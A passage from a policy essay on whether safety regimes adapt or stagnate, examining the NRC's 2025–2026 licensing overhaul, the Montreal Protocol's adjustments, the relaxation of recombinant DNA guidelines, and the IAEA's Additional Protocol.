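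Much depends on whether the first three layers still get built. If inspectors still ask for a justification based on cost, the designer in the example builds three layers and saves $610,000 by not building the other two. If meeting the 5-rem limit is enough, the designer may build none, giving up $3.64 million of benefit to save $1.5 million. With these numbers, someone who reads ALARA as "as low as possible" would have to build nine layers before wasting as much. Since the NRC has not found that radiation is less dangerous than it thought, any rise in doses would strictly count as erosion, though the rise would be small if designers left out only the fourth layer and beyond.

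The episode also comes close to testing the second diagnostic question. Under the order, NRC officials could be blamed for delay and excess cost. They gave up ALARA but kept the linear model and the dose limits, although the White House had attacked the model just as hard. This suggests, but does not show, that they kept the model because of the evidence and that caution had at least led them to read ALARA too broadly. A president's order does not make officials equally open to blame for too much caution and too little, and this one may have replaced one lopsided incentive with another.

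### Rules written for one kind of reactor

The NRC wrote its older licensing rules around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. A company that wants to cool its reactor with gas or molten sodium has to request exemptions from requirements that make no sense for its design. Mike Franovich, a senior NRC official, calls regulating by exemption "inherently inefficient".

Congress addressed this in 2019 with the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which required the NRC to create a framework that would suit any reactor technology. The resulting framework, Part 53, became final in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) describes it as the first such update since 1989. Part 53 lets designers show that they meet a safety standard in a way that fits their reactor, while the old rules prescribe particular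 equipment. The NRC finished about 21 months before the statutory deadline, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*.

How much the public loses under the old rules depends on how good the new reactors are. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that proponents expect them to be safer and cheaper than present ones, while sceptics doubt that they will be affordable and worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. No fleet of them exists to show who is right, which is the problem Wildavsky saw in demanding proof before trial.

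The cautious regulator's old rules also created a competitive stalemate in which no developer wanted to go first. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so the first company with a new type of reactor pays while the staff work out how the rules apply to it, and later applicants benefit from the answers. If the first review cost $60 million, the next one cost $30 million, and being first to market were worth only $20 million, every developer would rather be second.

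The *ADVANCE Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) contains remedies that fit this diagnosis, including changes to the fees for reviewing advanced reactors and prizes for developing them. A prize for going first has roughly the same effect on a developer as the fine on laggards has in the two-firm example.

Competition can also lead to caution. Rivalry contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, and Congress responded by requiring stricter reviews of every manufacturer's designs. Each such requirement may be justified when legislators adopt it, but later officials could be blamed for relaxing it.

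### Which rules met the deadline

Executive Order 14300 went much further than either statute. It required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. It also required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, with proposals due within nine months and final rules within 18, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The deadline for final rules was November 23, 2026.

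In March 2026 NRC officials still said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September Nieh expected the work to run "well into next year", according to an interview in Murphy's *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026). The table combines later announcements with the dates in *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, compiled on September 1.

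| Rule | Final version | Deadline met? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for 2026 | June 16, 2026 | Yes |
| Reuse of data from government test reactors | Announced October 22, 2026 | Decided in time, but publication was separate |
| Contested hearings | Published November 3, 2026 | Yes |
| Role of the reactor safety advisory committee | Published November 17, 2026 | Published in time, but takes effect in February 2027 at the earliest |
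| Microreactors | Planned for January 2027 | No |
| Environmental reviews | Planned for February 2027 | No |
| Radiation protection | Planned for February 2027 | No |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Planned for February 2027 | No |

Fifteen of the order's rules had planned dates in 2027. The NRC had finished several others on time, including one on expiry dates that mostly made small changes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. These tended to concern procedure, and the NRC missed the deadlines for most of the rules that govern how a reactor has to be built and run.

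The White House caused some of the delay itself. Since February 2025, independent agencies have had to send significant rules to its regulatory office for review. A fact sheet by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) shows that the review took 56 days for the microreactor proposal and 211 days for one on fusion machines. McGarity complained in 1992 that presidents kept adding such steps.

### The autumn rules and what they removed

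The rule on government test reactors lets companies reuse analyses and data from Department of Energy and Department of War (formerly Defense) demonstrations. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Heritage Foundation and two reactor start-ups among its supporters, who called the traditional route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies, pointed out that some of the data might be classified and that the departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC added a subsection to clarify that safety standards stay the same. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must also explain how the commercial plant will differ from the demonstration.

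The hearings rule applies when an outside party challenges a licence, a process that often took years. Cases now follow one of three tracks, designed to last up to 18, 12 or 6 months depending on their complexity, and a hearing begins soon after the NRC admits a challenge instead of waiting for the staff's technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The standard for admitting a challenge is basically the same. After public comment, the NRC dropped proposals to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers and to make challengers argue the substance of their case before the NRC had agreed to hear it, according to The National Law Review (2026).

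So public comment still changed rules that the White House wanted quickly. The advisory committee rule is more worrying for adaptability. Congress created the committee, which consists of outside experts on reactor safety, in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule concentrates the committee's work on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, which the committee's chairman welcomed as consistent with its mission. But the rule also ends the committee's three-yearly reviews of NRC research and its authority to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. That authority gave the committee a way to prompt changes to the rules, and something similar could have helped the controllers at Reagan National who wanted the helicopter route moved.

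On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a permitting law that gives some of the overhaul a firmer legal basis. The law revises nuclear licensing, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* lists its nuclear provisions, which cover hearings, uranium enrichment, NRC pay and the disclosure of Energy Department safety decisions. Keith (2026) reports in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* that the House version of the hearings provision drops mandatory hearings on certain applications when no affected party asks for one.

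### Faster reviews by a smaller agency

The NRC did all this while losing staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated a net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. GAO's *Nuclear Power* also found that the NRC had barely used the three hiring and pay powers that the ADVANCE Act gave it. It had awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers.

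Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which defends the overhaul, cites the GAO's figures. The workforce fell from 2,957 to 2,477, the agency dismissed only four people, and hiring had overtaken departures again by spring 2026. Most of the people the GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or the speed of reviews, but Commissioner Bradley Crowell was. In FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, he calls the trend unsustainable because the people leaving were the most experienced. Both accounts can be true, because an agency can lose much of its expertise years before anyone notices a difference.

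Inspection is a separate concern. In March, *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reported that an internal document seen by CNN proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 percent, while keeping the inspectors stationed permanently at each plant. The industry has a strong safety record and its own safety body, but one NRC employee told CNN that federal inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, drew a comparison with Fukushima, where years of collusion between the government and the operator had preceded the meltdown. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, judged that Trump's orders had compromised the agency's independence. Nieh rejects this, and told Murphy that the NRC makes its own decisions and won't approve anything unsafe to meet a deadline.

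NRC reviews got faster. The agency reviewed TerraPower's construction permit for a reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27, and approved construction of the first BWRX-300 small reactor in 14. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) credits "mundane but important practices" such as disciplined project management and clear communication. TerraPower had its permit by May 2026, when the NRC had completed only 5 of 27 planned rules. If the old rules allowed a review to finish nine months early, their wording can't have been the main obstacle. Part of the stagnation came from working habits, which managers can change without a rulemaking. However, TerraPower did use a method of safety analysis that was later included in Part 53.

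### Why so few reactors were built

The order's preamble blames regulation for the decline in reactor building. The government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. In NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American operator of nuclear plants, likewise calls regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem. An operator that wants quicker approvals is at least not using strict rules to keep newcomers out.

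But other causes explain much of the decline. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, and reactor orders had nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. About a dozen working reactors have shut down in recent years as they struggled to compete with cheap natural gas. These reactors already had licences, so slow licensing of new designs can't have closed them, although the cost of complying with operating rules may have contributed.

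Construction is the other large cause. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced American costs over five decades. "Soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first one, the opposite of what builders usually expect. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, labour productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry expected.

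The two reactors that were completed, at Vogtle in Georgia, fit this pattern. The NRC took nearly four years to license them, and the first began commercial operation in 2023, more than eleven years later. An 18-month review would have shortened the process of about fifteen years by a little over two years. The NRC also licensed two reactors of the same design at the V. C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 2012, but their owners abandoned them unfinished in 2017.

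Regulation may still be responsible for some of the "soft" costs in these figures, because safety rules also affect work on site, where a late design change can leave hundreds of people idle. That share is hard to separate out. A rule can also be stagnant without having caused an industry's decline. The economic evidence changes the benefit side of the test, since a better licensing rule is worth little when hardly anyone wants to build and becomes very valuable as data centres and new factories raise demand. Unchanged light-water rules may therefore have been tolerable in 2005 but seriously out of date by 2025.

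### Whether the long wait made the overhaul abrupt

When a regime puts off revisions for decades, it may become more likely that someone will make them all at once. Complaints accumulate, each with supporters and often a draft remedy, so a president who wants quick results already has a list of changes to make. Strictness can also lead politicians to bypass the regulator. One of Trump's orders lets the Energy and Defense departments authorise reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC, and four advanced test reactors had started up by July 4, 2026. If several bodies can approve reactors, developers can favour the quickest, which puts regulators under the same kind of competitive pressure as firms.

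Reform was more gradual than the order makes it look, however. Harrell (2026), in testimony supporting further reform, describes "nearly a decade" of aligned action by Congress, the White House and the agencies. Part 53 was already under way before the order, and not all supporters of reform asked for haste. Greenwald (2026), president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, praised the NRC's progress in testimony to Congress while stressing that the agency had to protect its integrity and the public's trust.

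Haste also makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. Three of the largest proposals, on environmental reviews, radiation protection and reactor licensing, had comment periods that closed within eleven days of one another in August 2026. A small group of independent experts would have had trouble studying all three properly.

One case can't establish that immobility leads to upheaval, because nobody knows what the same president would have done to an NRC that had revised its rules steadily. The FDA had adapted in practice, approving drugs on the basis of single trials for years, but its leaders still changed the formal default abruptly in February 2026, which gives some reason to doubt the link.

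## Safety regimes that changed and kept their purpose

Three well-known safety regimes have changed a great deal and still serve their original aims. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, became much stricter. American guidelines on genetic engineering began strict and became much looser. Under international nuclear safeguards, which exist to catch governments diverting nuclear material to weapons, inspectors once concentrated on declared sites and now also look for hidden ones. But all three regimes changed under conditions that many others lack, and parts of the ozone regime have recently stalled, so we can't assume from these cases that evidence will correct a rule that was wrong at first.

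### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

For decades, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In the early 1970s scientists warned that they could deplete the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. A convention signed in Vienna in March 1985 committed governments to research but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the thinning.

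The first limits were modest. The original wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, required countries to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. Developing countries had more time. The 50 percent cut would apply unless a two-thirds majority, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A deadlock would therefore have let the stricter limit take effect, whereas in the headlamp and helicopter cases deadlock preserved the old rule.

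Governments can tighten the limits through a procedure called **adjustment**, which has four steps:

1. Expert panels review the controls at least every four years, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* sets out.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. In 1987 that majority had to represent at least half of world consumption. Under the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), it has to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
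4. Six months after official notice, the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it.

The parties have reached consensus on every adjustment so far, but a government that thinks of holding out knows the others could outvote it.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can change the limits only for chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. The parties used both routes when they met in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect a little over eight months later, on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, did not take effect until August 1992.

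The table shows how far two rounds of adjustment moved the limits on the main CFCs in richer countries.

| Meeting | Cuts from the 1986 level | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20 percent from mid-1993, 50 percent from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50 percent from 1995, 85 percent from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 percent from 1994 | 1996 |

In little more than five years, a plan to halve CFC consumption became a ban that would start two years before the original deadline for halving. The main reason was new evidence. By the spring of 1988, aircraft and satellite measurements had tied the Antarctic ozone losses to chlorine from CFCs.

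The expert panels brought such findings to the negotiations. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, began setting them up in 1988, and the parties approved them at their first meeting a year later, according to *Assessment Panels*. The three current panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel may matter most for adaptability, because an industry that opposes a deadline usually argues that no substitute exists. The panel's more than 150 volunteer experts, many of them engineers from the affected industries, can judge whether one does.

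The treaty also dealt with the problem that whoever moves first loses ground to rivals. It restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country could not easily capture the market by refusing to join. This works like the fine on laggards in the two-firm example. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their extra costs. Mostafa Tolba, the UN environment chief who helped negotiate the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*.

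The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and its largest ozone deficit was 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). Weather affects the hole from year to year, so the slow fall in ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica, by about a third since 2000, is better evidence that the treaty works.

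### Replacements that needed a rule of their own

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). HFCs were not on the treaty's lists, so the parties could not use an adjustment and had to amend the treaty. They negotiated for seven years before agreeing on an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It took effect in January 2019 and commits countries to cut HFCs by 80 or 85 percent, on schedules that end between 2036 and 2047.

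Adoption has been wide but slow. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, and that Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Qatar were among those that had not. Almost all parties met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The secretariat projected that emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment.

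The amendment added an aim without weakening any ozone rule, so it does not meet the definition of erosion. One could still object that the regime did not keep its purpose, since HFCs do not harm ozone. The secretariat's legal answer is that the Vienna Convention obliges governments to protect health and the environment from adverse effects, including climate changes that affect the ozone layer. That seems a bit of a stretch, but the practical argument is stronger. The treaty's success had created the market for HFCs, and the bodies that had phased out the old refrigerants knew how to phase out the new ones.

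### Emissions that nobody had reported

Under the treaty, governments report their own production and trade. In May 2018, atmospheric measurements showed that some of the reports on CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had to be wrong.

The method compares how much a gas should decline with how much it does. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,000 units of a gas and natural processes destroy 2 percent a year, or 100 units. If old refrigerators and foam leak 50 units, the total should fall by 50. If it falls by only 25, emissions are 25 units higher than expected, unless air circulation has changed. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the decline of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They used atmospheric models to allow for circulation and concluded that emissions had risen by roughly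 a quarter, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The pattern of the measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, attributed 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and destroyed illegal stocks, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

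Some producers were breaking a sound rule, so the limits did not have to change. The case shows that a regime can reverse erosion within a year or two of discovering it. But the discovery came about five years after the emissions began to rise. The treaty did not require anyone to measure the air, so the discovery depended on American scientists and on two stations that happened to be downwind.

### Where the ozone regime has stalled

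A larger discrepancy, in emissions of HFC-23, opened around 2015 and has lasted much longer. HFC-23 is mostly an unwanted by-product of making another refrigerant, and it warms the climate 14,800 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century. Emissions in 2023 exceeded what governments had reported by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes, equal to about 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The treaty's scientists attribute 30 to 50 percent of the gap to eastern China. China's delegates said they were looking for the sources and asked why other countries were not doing the same.

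The parties have responded mainly by asking for more reports. In 2025 they removed a reference to eastern China from a draft decision after delegates objected to singling out a region. At their November 2026 meeting they encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on how to set up monitoring stations in regions that have few, or on stronger measures against illegal trade. A lack of trust explains some of this, and a lack of money may also contribute. The parties gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new, after a replenishment of nearly $1 billion three years earlier.

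The treaty also still relies on an old assumption that the evidence no longer supports. Its definition of "production" excludes chemicals that a factory uses up entirely as **feedstock**, meaning raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5 percent of this feedstock would escape. The technology panel now finds that leaks are higher than previously thought. In 2025 several governments proposed asking the panel how these leaks could affect the ozone layer, but others thought the work unnecessary or the reporting burdensome, and no decision followed.

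The lack of a limit on feedstock leaks is still a doubtful case of stagnation, because the 2025 proposals covered only data collection and no one involved estimated what a limit would cost. The refusal to collect the data is a clearer case. Collection would have cost little, the evidence for it was available, and the people who could have ordered it were present. The continued use of halon 1301 in aircraft fire extinguishers is not stagnation, because no effective alternative exists and the first condition of the test is therefore not met.

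Delegates in 2025 also discussed whether to review how the treaty's bodies operate. Many asked, "Things are working fine, so why change them?" The panels' experts are unpaid and the secretariat has lost staff, so the work that earned the treaty its reputation may be declining, and that reputation may make the decline harder to notice.

### A moratorium that led to looser rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

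In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would copy the DNA of animal viruses in bacteria. They conceded that the danger was a matter of judgement, since nobody had any evidence of harm. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines. Almost all scientists appear to have observed this voluntary moratorium, and advocates of a pause on AI now cite it as a precedent.

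About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. The summary statement, by Berg, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer, replaced the moratorium with precautions based on the estimated risk of each experiment, but kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. It also recommended that precautions be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more, so the original regime already allowed for later relaxation.

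The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to a sealed one (P4), with three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle biological level, no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could survive outside with the foreign DNA. A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 could survive a one-litre spill. The guidelines therefore required both kinds of containment for riskier work. To copy random pieces of primate DNA, for example, a researcher needed either a P4 laboratory with the middle level of biological containment or a P3 laboratory with the highest.

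Over the next six years the NIH relaxed these requirements in stages:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments and exemptions for several classes |
| January 1980 | P1 laboratories sufficient for most work in K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* |
| April 1982 | Case-by-case review in place of the remaining outright bans |

### Whether evidence loosened the DNA guidelines

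Years without an accident were weak evidence for relaxing the guidelines. If nobody falls ill while laboratories use strict containment, either the bacteria are harmless or the containment works. Researchers had to test the bacteria directly to find out which.

Few specialists in infectious disease had attended Asilomar. In June 1977 a group of them met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and reviewed what made bacteria dangerous. Their chairman reported that they agreed K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen by accident, because it lacks too many of the traits an epidemic strain needs. That same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria carrying those genes would seldom make working animal proteins by chance.

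Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH then deliberately recreated something close to the feared accident inside a P4 laboratory. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12. Live bacteria carrying a single copy in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, infected none of the mice fed or injected with them. Some other constructs, which carried two copies end to end, could infect mice by injection, but much less readily than the virus itself. The results, published in 1979, suggested that cloning a virus in bacteria usually made it less dangerous.

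This is a small-scale trial of the kind Wildavsky recommended, and it gave officials a publicly defensible reason to relax the rules. They needed one because, from 1978, the NIH director could make a major change only after a public notice, a comment period, a review by the advisory committee and a finding that the change posed no significant risk.

It is surprising that officials relaxed the guidelines, since they could expect blame for an epidemic. Part of the explanation is that the people hurt by excessive strictness were easy to identify. They were scientists who knew which experiments they could not do, and many of them advised the NIH. It also helped that a single agency could revise the guidelines. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to turn them into law but passed none. If it had passed one, each relaxation would probably have taken longer.

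The same facts support the less flattering account in the historian Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), which argues that scientific and commercial interests drove the relaxation and that the evidence was narrower than officials suggested. Some participants at Falmouth complained that the summary left out their doubts. An epidemic was only one of the dangers, and a finding about K-12 revealed little about other bacteria. By 1980 companies were also competing to sell products made with the technique. The NIH responded to some of these concerns in 1978 by putting more members of the public on its advisory committee and requiring that a fifth of each local biosafety committee come from outside the institution.

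Both accounts are probably partly right. Relaxing the rules counts as adaptation where evidence of a smaller hazard supported it, and the evidence for K-12 was fairly good. That evidence is not false just because interests can explain why the NIH acted on it quickly. The general impression that Asilomar proved scientists could regulate themselves is harder to defend. The meeting set aside deliberate misuse and wider ethical questions, and it did not settle the matter for everyone. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had studied the question. The panel decided the work could go ahead with some extra safeguards.

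### Inspectors who checked what governments declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, requires these countries to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. An IAEA committee negotiated the details between June 1970 and early 1971, producing a model agreement known as INFCIRC/153.

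West Germany and Japan, which had growing nuclear industries, worried that inspectors would interrupt production and leak trade secrets. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union to accept inspections, so companies in those countries would have had an advantage. The American and British governments had offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors as reassurance, but the non-nuclear countries also insisted on written limits on inspections. INFCIRC/153, the model for inspection agreements under the treaty, requires the IAEA to avoid hampering industry and to protect commercial secrets. It normally confines routine inspectors to agreed "strategic points" and lets a government object to individual inspectors.

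It even caps the amount of inspection. For a plant handling plutonium, the yearly ceiling is 30√E inspector-days, where E is the larger of the plant's inventory and its annual throughput in kilograms, although small plants have a minimum ceiling. A plant with 400 kilograms can receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, while one with 1,600 kilograms, four times as much, can receive only twice as many, or 1,200. The IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. That is 2 percent of the plutonium at the smaller plant but only 0.5 percent at the larger one, where inspectors could more easily miss the loss.

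The agreement did not forbid a search for hidden material. It obliges the IAEA to make sure that safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear material, and it provides for special inspections beyond the routine ones. But the IAEA had never used special inspections to look for an undeclared site. Its inspectors compared a government's accounts with the material in its declared plants, and if the two matched, they reported no diversion.

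Iraq passed these checks through the 1980s. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel where it should be. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 gave inspectors far wider access. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. They also learned that in 1990 Iraq had begun a crash plan to take enriched uranium out of the inspected fuel between visits and build a bomb with it.

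As in the failure behind the 737 MAX, people had largely followed rules that no longer covered the main danger. The negotiators of 1970 assumed that a government would cheat by diverting material from a declared plant, because a secret fuel cycle would be too expensive to build. Iraq showed that a determined government could afford one.

### The Additional Protocol and its limits

The IAEA began with changes that its existing agreements permitted. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The board also asked governments to report new facilities when they decided to build them, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors started wiping surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal enrichment missing from a plant's records.

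The IAEA's power to carry out special inspections soon proved weak. In 1992, analysis of samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites, and North Korea refused. The agency's board reported the refusal to the Security Council, but inspectors did not get into the sites.

Broader access required new legal authority. The board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, after four more years of work, including another committee negotiation in which governments again raised concerns about commercial secrecy. Countries that adopt the protocol must describe their whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours'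 notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting, and can take environmental samples. In return, governments can shield sensitive equipment from view, and the IAEA is not allowed to check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

The Protocol added to the old agreements, which stayed in force, a kind of change Mahoney and Thelen call layering. The model text came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and countries took much longer to adopt it. More than 140 now have. Where the Protocol applies, the IAEA can investigate whether a country has undeclared nuclear activities, a question it largely ignored before 1991.

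The Additional Protocol's main limit is that adoption is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can stay out. Syria had not adopted it in 2007, when Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor. Iran applied the Protocol provisionally from 2003, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. Brazil has long refused to sign, partly to avoid exposing its enrichment technology, much as West Germany and Japan worried about their trade secrets in 1970. Even where the Protocol applies, inspectors have far less freedom than they had in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

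### How far the three cases generalise

Each case had an advantage that weakens the optimistic conclusion that a regime can start with imperfect rules, provide for review, and rely on evidence to correct the rules.

A small number of chemical companies made CFCs. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. These companies were also the most likely to sell the replacements, which were newer and more expensive, so a ban threatened them less than it would have threatened an industry with nothing else to sell. DuPont opposed strict controls for years but promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs. Some substitutes were not ready, however, because companies had cut back research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and returned to it only as controls approached. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the treaty's technology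 assessments then helped industry find alternatives faster than expected. A rule can therefore help make stricter rules possible, provided that a substitute is feasible.

The DNA guidelines were easy to relax because the hazard turned out to be small. If the mice had fallen ill, the same procedures might have led to tighter rules, but nobody can tell whether scientists would have accepted them as readily as the looser ones. Nuclear safeguards changed only after a war revealed that they had failed.

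| Condition | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime provided for review of its technical rules | Yes, every four years | Yes | No fixed schedule |
| One body could change the rules for everyone | For chemicals already listed | For NIH-funded research | No, each country has to accept |
| Measurements did not depend on the regulated parties' reports | Yes, with regional gaps | Partly, since scientists tested their own field | Hardly, before 1991 |
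| Revision suited powerful interests | Eventually | Yes | Partly |
| A serious failure came first | Ozone loss, but before the rules | No | Yes |

These regimes changed after somebody measured the hazard directly instead of relying on reports from the regulated parties. Air samples revealed the CFC-11 emissions, experiments on mice showed what cloned viruses could do, and inspectors in Iraq found undeclared equipment. Each regime's founding aim was also separate from its technical details, so people could argue about a chemical schedule or a laboratory category without reopening the question of why the regime existed.

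The three regimes differ in their power to decide, which seems to explain much of the difference in how fast they changed. The London adjustments bound every party in eight months, while some countries have stayed outside the Additional Protocol for almost thirty years. But all three regimes were chosen because they changed, so we cannot tell from them how often regimes with the same features fail to change.

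The ozone regime is a better comparison because its recent difficulties arose under the same panels and four-year reviews that had worked before. Some of the difference is procedural. The feedstock exemption is part of the treaty's definitions, so ending it would probably take an amendment. But the parties needed only an ordinary decision to ask for better information about feedstock leaks, and they could not agree on that either. In 1990 the panels were advising governments about chemicals that producers were already preparing to replace, whereas feedstocks are raw materials for products that companies still want to make. Feedstock leaks are also easier to overlook when fewer people measure them.

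## Whether any design avoids both kinds of stagnation

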